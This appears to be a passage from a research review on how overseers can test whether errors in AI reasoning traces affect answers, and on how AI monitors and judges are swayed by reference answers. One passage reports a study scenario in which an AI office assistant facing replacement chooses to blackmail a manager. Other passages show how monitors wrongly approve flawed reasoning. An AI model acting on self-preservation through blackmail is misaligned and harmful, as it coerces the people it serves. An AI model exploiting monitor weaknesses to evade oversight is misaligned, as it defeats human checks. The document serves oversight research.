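A model can also seem to depend on a step when it is only copying an answer from it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models complete solutions to school arithmetic problems, with some steps altered, and asked for the answer. For Qwen 2.5-3B, altering the first or middle third of a solution did not lower accuracy, but altering the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. This drop looks like evidence that the model relies on the final steps of the calculation.

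But the last third also contained a line such as "The answer is 24", and the alteration changed that number too. When Garcia removed the line and left the rest of the reasoning in place, altering the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76.

Garcia also paired right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong final lines. The 3B model was correct 95% of the time when wrong reasoning ended in a right final line, and 40% of the time when right reasoning ended in a wrong one. In separate tests that also combined right reasoning with a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from that line in 63% of cases, Qwen 2.5-7B in every case, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. When Garcia removed the answer line, the 32B model got every problem right, and altering any third of the solution lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points.

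The smaller models still needed their reasoning when they solved problems themselves. Garcia stopped the 3B model after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. When it read a finished solution instead, it mostly copied the last line.

Jia and Mu avoided most of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step, including the answer line. Some of their verbal errors asserted a wrong answer, but Gemma followed the different kinds of verbal error at broadly similar rates.

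Garcia proposes three controls for experiments of this kind:

- Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well, its answers may not come from the reasoning, and editing the steps will reveal little about them.
- Record where the solution states the final answer.
- Alter the early, middle and late parts separately, and report all three results.

Garcia also recommends repeating the experiment without the answer line. The replacement text needs care, because when Garcia substituted a filler sentence about verifying the computation, Phi-3-mini put the wrong sign on 58 of 100 answers, even though the other steps were intact.

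### After the answer has settled

Many traces go on long after the model has reached its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next.

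The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the trace for gemma-4-26B and 43–68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it and removed the later text.

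After a model's answer appears to settle internally, the text it writes often looks like careful checking, with words such as "wait" and new attempts at the same calculation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced steps that nine open models had written after this point, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. An overseer should therefore hesitate to count a model's closing "check" as further support for its answer.

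The point after which errors stop mattering varies between traces. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that influence on the answer peaked 70–85% of the way through shorter solutions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An overseer has to test the trace at hand by cutting it just before the faulty step and asking the model for its answer. If the model already gives its original answer, the step did not produce it.

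The faulty step may still have kept the model from correcting a wrong answer. Suppose the model settles on 400 mg, then checks the dose with a faulty multiplication that also gives 400 mg. The overseer can cut the trace before the check to show that the check did not produce the answer, but a correct multiplication might have exposed the mistake. To find out, the overseer has to correct the check and let the model continue.

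### When no single step seems to matter

A model can need its reasoning to reach an answer even if deleting any one sentence doesn't change that answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on school arithmetic, reasoning raised accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting a sentence changed the answer only about 4% of the time. The model could presumably recover the missing content from the question or the other sentences. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time.

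The most striking case, Kimi-K2.5, is less secure. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the arithmetic by 94 points, while single deletions from that reasoning changed about 1% of its answers. But without reasoning, Kimi scored 3% on a test whose only answers were "positive" and "negative". Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. The same failure may have lowered its arithmetic score without reasoning, in which case the 94 points overstate how much the reasoning helped.

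A model can also write a deleted idea back in a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where an AI office assistant learns that a manager is about to replace it and is having an affair. They took traces that ended in blackmail and regenerated them from each sentence 100 times. Sentences that set out a plan tended to come back, but removing them for good had a large effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on that choice, although a reader might take them for the model's motive.

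Macar and colleagues also compared handwritten edits with edits the model generated. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage the blackmail changed the outcome little, and the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So if an answer stays the same after a clumsy handwritten correction, the overseer has learned little about whether it depended on that step.

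Reading the trace cannot replace these experiments. Lee and colleagues used the text to draw graphs of the links between steps, then compared those links with how much hiding one step changed the model's probabilities for a later one. For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the effect of hiding a step predicted the links in the text hardly better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to read traces and judge which steps the answer did not need. It was right at most 60% of the time, while classifiers that used the original model's internal activations were right at least 80% of the time.

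### Testing a real error

The experiments mostly start with a sound trace and plant an error. An overseer starts with a trace that already contains one, and can adapt the method as follows:

1. Find the first error that derails the argument and that no later step corrects. *InT* (2026) gives a similar rule to an AI model that looks for errors to repair.
2. Delete everything after the faulty step, including any statement of the answer. If the answer also appears earlier, remove it there too.
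3. Leave the error in place and have the model continue 20 times. This shows how much its answer varies without any edit.
4. Correct the step and have the model continue another 20 times. If possible, use a correct version that the model writes itself when asked to regenerate the step.
5. Change the step to a value that ought to produce a different answer, and have the model continue 20 times.
6. Ask the question 20 times without allowing any reasoning.

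Correcting the faulty step shows whether the error changed the answer, but the overseer also needs to change the step deliberately to see whether the model uses it at all. In the rounding example from the first section, correcting the child's weight from 22 kg to 20 kg still gives 300 mg, which could mean either that the slip was harmless or that the model never used the weight. Changing the weight to 40 kg distinguishes the two, because a model that uses the weight should now answer 600 mg.

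| Step corrected | Step deliberately changed | No reasoning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer | Any result | Any result | The error affected the answer. |
| Original answer | Answer follows the change | Answers vary | The model used the step, but the error was harmless. |
| Original answer | Original answer | Answers vary | The model needed some reasoning, but not this step alone. |
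| Original answer | Original answer | Original answer | The answer probably did not depend on the written reasoning. |

The overseer should compare the corrected runs with the runs that kept the error, rather than with the single original answer. If the original answer appears in 18 of 20 runs with the error and 6 of 20 without it, the error clearly mattered. A drop from 18 to 15 could easily be chance, so the overseer should do more runs. It also helps to reword the faulty step without correcting it. If rewording changes the answer as often as correcting does, the model is reacting to the edit, and the test provides little evidence about the error.

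If correcting the step changes the answer, the argument no longer supports the original answer, but the new one may still be wrong. In Advani's example from the second section, a small model calculated 15% of 80 by writing "80 × 0.2 = 12". An overseer who corrects only the multiplication will get 16, replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Overseers should check the rest of the argument before relying on the new result.

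The harmless error in the second row gives an overseer the strongest reason to keep the answer. The model used the faulty step, but correcting it doesn't change the answer. An overseer who has also checked the remaining steps has a sound argument for the answer.

In the third row, the overseer should read the continuations. Some may openly restore the right weight, while others may reach the dose another way. Changing two or three related steps together in a few more runs can show whether those steps carry the same information.

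### An answer that survives may never have had support

The last row is easy to misread as evidence that the answer is robust and the error can be forgiven. Suppose the model copied 300 mg from an old note and then wrote out a calculation. The pharmacist corrects an error in the calculation and gets 300 mg in every run. They get the same answer when they change the weight to 40 kg and when they remove the reasoning. The answer stays the same because the model copied it from the note.

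The error didn't affect the dose because the model didn't use the calculation. But if the pharmacist trusted the dose because the model seemed to have worked it out, that is no longer a reason to trust it, and it wouldn't have been a good one even if the calculation had been correct. The dose could still be wrong, just as a verdict can be wrong even when an appeal court finds that an error didn't affect it.

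The overseer is then left with the model's record on questions where it gives the same answer with and without reasoning. That record may be very good, since many of those questions are easy for the model. On school arithmetic, Gemma still gave the right answer after almost every planted error. But Jia and Mu had selected only questions that Gemma had already answered correctly, so any answer that didn't change was bound to be right. An overseer doesn't know whether the original answer was right, and a model that had copied 400 mg from an outdated note would repeat it just as consistently in all 80 runs.

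The test measures how much an answer depends on the reasoning, but reasoning can push a model toward either a right or a wrong answer. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-9B got 99% of a set of logic puzzles right, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answers. The original reasoning affected the model's confidence, but an overseer would have been wrong to treat it as support for those answers.

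### Where the test is weak

Most of the evidence comes from small open models. Jia and Mu tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Garcia tested 3 to 32 billion, and Scalena and colleagues tested 14 to 26 billion. Garcia's answer-line effect nearly vanished at 32 billion, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Overseers need to run the test on the model they use, with the kinds of questions they ask it.

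Planted errors also differ from a model's own. Gemma had already solved each problem correctly before Jia and Mu inserted a mistake, so it had a good chance of recovering. A model that makes its own mistake may have misunderstood something, and would then probably be less likely to notice the mistake. It may even return to the mistake after someone corrects it. If the corrected runs keep reverting to 22 kg, their unchanged answers do not show that the error was harmless.

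Repeated runs take time and money, and Macar and colleagues consider their version too expensive for real-time monitoring. Recalculating a single dose is usually quicker. The test is more useful when nobody can easily check the answer, or when the same kind of error keeps appearing and the overseer wants to know whether it affects the answers.

Many overseers cannot run the full test because the companies behind closed models often hide the reasoning or prevent users from editing it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed reasoning into 12 open models, but found that some closed models use signatures to protect their reasoning from changes. When they supplied the flawed reasoning through the conversation instead, models often treated it as the user's writing. A model that rejects a user's mistake might still follow the same mistake in its own reasoning, so an unchanged answer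 in that setting is only weak evidence that the step did not matter.

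## Do reviewers judge the reasoning by its conclusion?

Overseers can't weigh an error until someone has noticed it and judged it fairly, which is harder for a reviewer who already has a view about the answer. A pharmacist who is sure that 300 mg is right may miss the error in "44 ÷ 2 = 22 kg", and one who is sure that it is wrong may find fault with a sound calculation.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

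People can go on believing something after they accept that their evidence for it was worthless, which psychologists call belief perseverance. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments of the kind Harman relied on, with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then heard that they had done well or badly. The researchers had assigned these results at random, and afterwards told the participants so. Participants accepted this, but the fake results still influenced how they rated their own ability.

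In the second experiment, observers watched someone else receive a result and overheard the explanation that it was fake. They kept their first impressions too, so vanity can't be the whole cause. They were in a similar position to an overseer who reads a convincing calculation and later hears that it was wrong.

A fuller debriefing, which also explained how impressions persist, generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves. So when a hospital withdraws a faulty calculation, it may help to warn staff that their feeling that 300 mg is right could come from that calculation. The comparison is limited because the participants' random results gave no evidence of their ability, so any lingering effect was a mistake, whereas the pharmacist may still have the model's record as evidence about the dose.

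Language models can also fail to withdraw a conclusion. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on short arguments. In one example, a student studies late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one, so she will study late. The models then received another premise, that she will study late if the library stays open. Since the library might close, the conclusion no longer follows. These models generally struggled to revise their conclusions, and those that revised more readily tended to do worse when the extra premise gave no reason for a change.

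### Plausible conclusions and invalid arguments

In belief perseverance, a discredited reason still affects what people think of the conclusion. In belief bias, the conclusion affects what they think of the reason. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) defines belief bias as a tendency to accept conclusions that fit one's prior beliefs, whether or not they follow, and cites a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues. Consider two arguments:

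- All penicillins are antibiotics, and some antibiotics cause rashes, so some penicillins cause rashes.
- All dogs are animals, and some animals lay eggs, so some dogs lay eggs.

The arguments have the same invalid form, but the flaw is much easier to miss in the one about penicillin because its conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the same bias in most of the 14 language models it tested. They did better when a valid argument had a plausible conclusion or an invalid one had an implausible conclusion.

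Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how much a right answer makes people less likely to mark down flawed reasoning in school arithmetic. In the study, 195 American adults each solved three problems and graded nine written solutions, with a small bonus for each correct response. They recognised 83% of the sound solutions as flawless. They marked down 80% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 75% of those with right answers.

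A right answer therefore seems to have made people only slightly more lenient. Even that gap may have another cause, because the two sets of solutions contained different flaws. An AI model wrote the solutions with wrong answers. Most of the solutions with right answers began as sound ones, and the researchers removed a step, shuffled the steps, or deleted from the question a fact the solution relied on. When a step was missing, people did little better than chance.

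### Which flaws readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also found that readers had the most trouble with missing steps. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short scenario, an AI model's moral verdict on it and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning had no errors, and in the rest the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

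| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because readers have to know what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. In unaltered explanations from six AI models, omissions were the most common of the three flaws.

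The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Readers reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. Confident wording did not raise trust, which was 2.7 for both confident and neutral explanations.

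Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who saw error-free reasoning (3.1 compared with 3.2), while readers who noticed one rated their trust at 2.0. Agreement and trust were correlated, and both were lower among people who reported errors. This pattern could arise because people stop checking once they like the verdict, or because they check first and then reject verdicts with bad reasoning behind them. Park and colleagues say they have not shown that agreement reduces attention.

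AI reviewers had the same weakness. Six models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. Asked a general question about errors, an AI judge found 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean explanations. When the prompt listed the types of error, the judge found 79% of omissions and wrongly flagged the same share of clean explanations. When the prompt asked only about omissions, the judge found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations. An omission flag is therefore stronger evidence when the judge has the list. Its flags are then about four times as likely on reasoning with a missing step as on clean reasoning, compared with 1.8 times when it is asked only about omissions.

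### What happens when a monitor sees the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested the answer's influence directly by showing AI monitors the same reasoning with different information about which answer was correct. They used the physics solutions from the second section, including the 24 that reached a right answer despite an error. Eight monitors first judged each solution without a reference answer. In other runs, they saw the reference answer, presented either as an unverified suggestion or as known to be correct. The prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

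The monitors scored higher when they had the reference answer, but they may not have judged the reasoning any better. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, rose from 64% to 80%. A program that only compared the final answer with the reference would have scored 89% without reading any reasoning. It would have caught every solution with a wrong answer but missed all 24 flawed solutions with a correct one.

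Similarly, with the reference answer, monitors flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, while the rate for flawed solutions with right answers changed by −8.3 points (95% range −19.6 to +3.0). The experiment had only 24 of these flawed solutions, so it can't establish that the reference answer made monitors worse at finding their errors, but there is no sign that the answer helped.

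The solutions in these comparisons might also differ in other ways. The researchers therefore kept each solution fixed and gave seven of the monitors a false reference answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct.

| Solutions | Reference answer supplied | Compared with | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 with errors and wrong answers | The solution's own wrong answer | The true answer | −65.9 points |
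| The same 82 | The solution's own wrong answer | No answer | −38.9 points |
| 50 with sound reasoning and right answers | A wrong answer from another model | The true answer | +58.0 points |

The false answers removed specific, correct objections as well as vague suspicions. In 177 cases, a monitor with no reference answer had identified the exact first false step. It passed only two of those solutions when it then saw the true answer, but 98 (55%) when it saw the solution's wrong answer marked as correct.

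The opposite happened with sound solutions. In 199 cases, a monitor passed a solution paired with the true answer but flagged the same solution paired with a false one. In 165 of these (83%), the monitor blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion, although the reasoning contained no known error.

Stronger monitors were also affected. fable-5 was the most accurate of the eight when given no reference answer. Of the flawed solutions it judged in both conditions, it flagged 83% without a reference answer and 19% when the wrong answer was presented as the correct one.

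False reference answers also occur without anyone planting them. While preparing the questions, the researchers closely checked 99 from the original set and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, a monitor with access to the key will probably approve the reasoning. A monitor that relies on an outdated dosing table in a hospital could approve flawed reasoning in the same way.

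### Errors that leave the answer intact

Other researchers plant errors in the reasoning but leave the correct answer unchanged. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) uses this method to audit CoT-Pass@k, a published measure of reasoning. The simpler Pass@k records whether a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts, so lucky guesses count. CoT-Pass@k counts a right answer only if an AI judge also approves the reasoning.

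The researchers took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. The table shows how often three judges approved each version. The paper that introduced CoT-Pass@k used R1-distill as its judge.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
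| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges approved solutions with a changed number as often as untouched ones, so their approval was no evidence that a solution was free of such errors. This may slightly overstate the problem, because most of the solutions were very long and nobody checked by hand whether later steps used the changed number, so some edits may have looked like harmless typos. But the judges had instructions to confirm that the reasoning was free of errors.

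The last two rows suggest that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were checking whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, which is easier than checking whether either is right. When only the final answer was wrong, it contradicted the reasoning just above it, and these judges usually detected the error. When the wrong number appeared throughout, they approved more solutions, even though more of the text was false.

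Sun and colleagues also gave their grading task to nine leading reasoning models, which could solve at least 94.7% of the problems. The models marked down at least 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right, GPT-5 caught 52% of the flawed solutions, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, caught 83%. People caught 75%, and they graded solutions to only the easier problems.

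Some of these verdicts are debatable. In one solution, the student used an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there must be 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that the student never wrote. The student did write, in inflated language, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. A lenient teacher might have given some credit for this, since it confirms the answer without deriving it.

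Stronger evidence comes from a test of four open models as reviewers. Researchers took solutions that a model had passed despite flawed reasoning, and increased the correct final answer by one without changing the reasoning. Each model then rejected between 50% and 87% of the flawed solutions it had passed, so the correct answer had been helping them pass.

The problem also arises with real students. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 answers from a mathematics platform. One question was (−8) − (−5). A student might argue that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the numbers are negative, so the answer is −3. The answer is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

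A small model trained for the task caught 98% of misconceptions behind wrong answers but only 57% of those behind right ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught 91% and 84%, respectively. Only about 2% of responses combined a right answer with a misconception, so even Gemini would raise roughly four false alarms for each real case. About 71% of these cases came from just two questions, in which a common mistake happens to produce the right number. A teacher can expose such a mistake by changing the numbers in the question, and an overseer can test a model's method the same way.

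### When good writing sells a wrong answer

Reasoning can also affect how reviewers judge the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether AI judges rated answers as correct with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. In one test, the answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got only 23% of 500 factual questions right.

When the same model acted as the judge, it accepted 58% of the answers when it saw only the answers and 88% when it could also read the reasoning. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from 34% to 25%, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter when it could read the reasoning, and the share of answers it accepted fell from 43% to 19%. The share of its accepted answers that were right rose from 49% to 69%, but it also rejected 44% of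 the right answers, up from 9%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

Claude's results suggest that a capable reviewer may do better with the reasoning than without it, but can also be too quick to reject an answer because the reasoning looks poor. This is a mild form of the argument from fallacy.

### When the answer is fair evidence about the reasoning

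Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational to use a reliable answer to judge the reasoning. In their data, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did. Learning that an answer is right should therefore make a monitor less suspicious of the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the monitor has found a step that looks wrong, and that such steps are ten times as common in flawed solutions as in sound ones. Without a reference answer, the chance that the solution contains an error is 89%. If the answer turns out to be right, the chance falls to 65%, so the monitor should be less confident but still report the step. If such steps were only three times as common in flawed solutions, the chance would fall from 71% to 36%, and the monitor could reasonably drop the objection.

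If an answer is wrong, there must be an error somewhere, because sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer. So the monitors that saw a false reference answer beside sound reasoning were right, given the information in the prompt, to conclude that something had gone wrong. The prompt's request for a step number also encouraged them to name one. But they were wrong to report a sound step as false. An overseer who acted on that report would change sound reasoning when the error was in the reference answer.

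The monitors also identified the exact first false step more often when given the reference answer, in 38% of flawed solutions compared with 26% without it. Someone trying to repair a solution known to be wrong therefore has good reason to give the reviewer the right answer.

An overseer who treats the reviewer's verdict as further evidence about the answer can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a pharmacist is 90% sure that 300 mg is the right dose, after taking into account that the model and the hospital's dosing table agree. A monitor that can see the table then approves the model's calculation. If the pharmacist treats this approval as independent evidence that is three times as likely when the dose is right as when it is wrong, their confidence rises to 96%. But if the monitor would have approved any calculation that ended in 300 mg, its approval adds no evidence beyond the table,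 which the pharmacist has already counted, so their confidence should stay at 90%.

Doubt about a conclusion can also lead a reviewer to object to the reasoning. A doctor thinks a dose looks too high and says so when asking a colleague to check the calculation. The colleague, now expecting a mistake, objects to a rounding step, and the doctor takes the objection as confirmation. If the colleague objected only because of the doctor's remark, the doctor has learned nothing new about the dose.

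### Judging the reasoning first

The remedy is for a reviewer to judge the reasoning before learning whether the answer is right. The reviewer should receive the question and the reasoning, but no reference answer and no hint that anyone doubts or trusts the result. They should write down which step is faulty, what is wrong with it and how sure they are, and only then see what else the overseer knows about the answer.

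Yeadon and colleagues tried a version of this by showing each monitor its own earlier verdict and the true answer, then letting it revise the verdict. Monitors located errors best in this setup, naming the exact step in 42% of flawed solutions. They also flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed.

But monitors that committed to a verdict first were still influenced by the answer. Those that learned the answer was right withdrew more of their flags than those that only had a chance to reconsider. The difference was 41 percentage points on sound solutions, which was an improvement, but it was also 19 points on solutions that did contain an error. An overseer should therefore keep both the first verdict and the revised one. The first can count as evidence about the answer. The revised one is useful for finding and repairing the error, but it should not count as a separate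 reason to believe or doubt the answer.

It also helps to ask about the reasoning in a separate request. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), an AI judge rated the overall quality of explanations of why a system had refused someone's request. Its ratings tracked whether the explanation gave usable advice more closely when it had just answered a question about the advice than when it was asked only about quality. The earlier question made the quality rating look like a better measure of usable advice than it was. Asking whether an answer is right could similarly affect a rating of its reasoning if both questions are in the same request.

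Monitors that aren't given the reference answer can usually still see the AI's answer at the end of its reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues tried revealing the reasoning to monitors one step at a time. Balanced accuracy fell from 64% to 61%, and monitors identified the exact flawed step in 20% of flawed solutions, down from 26%. Hiding the conclusion may not have caused the drop, because this method also required a separate decision at every step, which gave weaker monitors more chances to raise a false alarm.

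A capable reviewer can also work out the answer independently. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, requires its AI judge to do this before reading the answer's conclusion when a question applies the law to a set of facts. This should protect the judge from persuasive writing. However, Sun and colleagues found that AI graders often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched and then excused the flaws in the reasoning. GRACE also requires the judge to name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks, which discourages vague objections but doesn't prevent undeserved full marks. To catch those, the overseer could ask the judge to state which earlier steps or given facts each step follows from.

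An overseer can also measure how much a particular reviewer's verdicts depend on the answer. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend testing a judge on several hundred solutions with planted errors and unchanged answers before relying on its verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues suggest pairing the same reasoning with different reference answers. If a hospital's monitor approves a calculation when the table lists 300 mg and rejects the same calculation when the table lists 400 mg, the pharmacist should not treat its verdict as a check of the arithmetic.

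## When is it worth deriving the answer again, and what makes a second derivation informative?

When an overseer finds a real error in the reasoning, deriving the answer again is worth the time or money only if the result could change what the overseer does next.

### Comparing the three options

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the gain from using a right answer, L the loss from using a wrong one, and c the cost of deriving it again. Suppose for now that the second derivation is completely reliable, and that the overseer will use the first answer only if the second confirms it. On average, the options are then worth:

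- Keeping the answer: pB − (1 − p)L
- Discarding it: 0
- Deriving it again: pB − c

An overseer who re-derives the answer gets the gain whenever the first answer is right and never suffers the loss, but always has to do the extra work. The table sets the gain from a right answer at B = 100 and the loss from a wrong one at L = 300. It compares a first answer with a 22% chance of being right, the figure for physics solutions with an error in their reasoning, to one with a 90% chance.

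| Chance of being right | Cost of re-deriving | Keep | Discard | Re-derive | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 10 | −212 | 0 | 12 | Re-derive |
| 90% | 10 | 60 | 0 | 80 | Re-derive |
| 22% | 40 | −212 | 0 | −18 | Discard |
| 90% | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 | Keep |

With these stakes, keeping the answer is better than discarding it only if p is above L/(B + L), or 75%. At a cost of 10, re-deriving is the best option for any p between 10% and about 97%. At a cost of 40, that range narrows to 40–87%. At any cost above 75, re-deriving is never the best option.

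The formula pB − c fits a check that can only confirm or reject an answer. A crash test, for example, can show that a car design is unsafe without supplying a better one. But a pharmacist who recalculates a dose gets the right dose whether or not the original was correct, so re-deriving is worth B − c. When c is 40, this equals 60, which is far better than discarding an answer with a 22% chance of being right and the same as keeping one with a 90% chance.

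### When the second derivation can also be wrong

Few second derivations are completely reliable. Let r be the chance that the second answer is right, and a the chance that the two answers match if both are wrong. If they do match, the chance that they are right is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)a)

The numerator is the chance that both answers are right, and the denominator adds the chance that both derivations give the same wrong answer. In the physics study, p after finding an error was 0.224, and the models were right 65% of the time overall, so r = 0.65 is a reasonable figure for a fresh attempt. With these values, agreement raises confidence from 22% to 84% if wrong answers rarely match (a = 0.1), but only to 47% if they often match (a = 0.6).

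With the stakes in the table, the overseer should use an answer that has an 84% chance of being right, but not one that has a 47% chance. If the answers disagree, the second has a 61% chance of being right when a = 0.1 and a 73% chance when a = 0.6, so the overseer should use neither answer. When a = 0.6, the overseer will discard the answer whether or not the two match, so the second derivation is wasted. Even when a = 0.1, the second derivation is worth only about 6 before its cost, because the answers match 17% of the time and some of those matches are wrong. If it costs 10, the overseer would do better to discard the answer without deriving it again.

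### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured *a* directly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been choosing among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often when the two models shared a company or an architecture. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

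The matching rate can also be high without multiple-choice options. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) had one model answer each problem in four formats. When two of its answers to the same problem were both wrong, they were identical 34–40% of the time. At that rate, the formula above would give a confidence of about 57–61% after agreement.

Using models from different developers helps more in some subjects than in others. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four such models solve each problem once without seeing one another's work. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When they agreed on a wrong GPQA answer, every model had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a thermochemical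 quantity in the default textbook unit. Similarly, several models that had all learned an outdated guideline of 15 mg per kilogram would agree on 300 mg.

Adding voters does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters who are each right 80% of the time. With most of the error correlations measured between open-weight models from different families, the majority would still make 21–90% as many errors as a single voter.

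A weaker model can be a better check than a strong one if its mistakes differ more from the first model's. Suppose the weaker model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers match the first model's 10% of the time. Agreement then raises confidence in the first model's answer from 22% to 66%, compared with 47% for the stronger model, whose wrong answers match 60% of the time. The weaker model will agree less often, though.

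*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern among AI judges choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, six leading models provided as much independent evidence as 1.9 judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. An overseer may therefore do better to check whether a small model agrees than to give it an equal vote.

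### Asking the same model again

The simplest way to get a second derivation is to run the same model on the same prompt again. This exposes random slips, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1. When at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of such cases. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

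The formula also assumes that the second derivation is equally likely to be right whether or not the first one was, which is far from true for a rerun. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.5 attempted 100 questions 20 times each. It got 27 right every time and 25 wrong every time. The published counts imply that a second run would be right about 86% of the time after a right first run, but about 16% after a wrong one. With those rates in place of the single 65%, agreement raises confidence from 22% to 75% when a = 0.1, and to 33% when a = 0.6.

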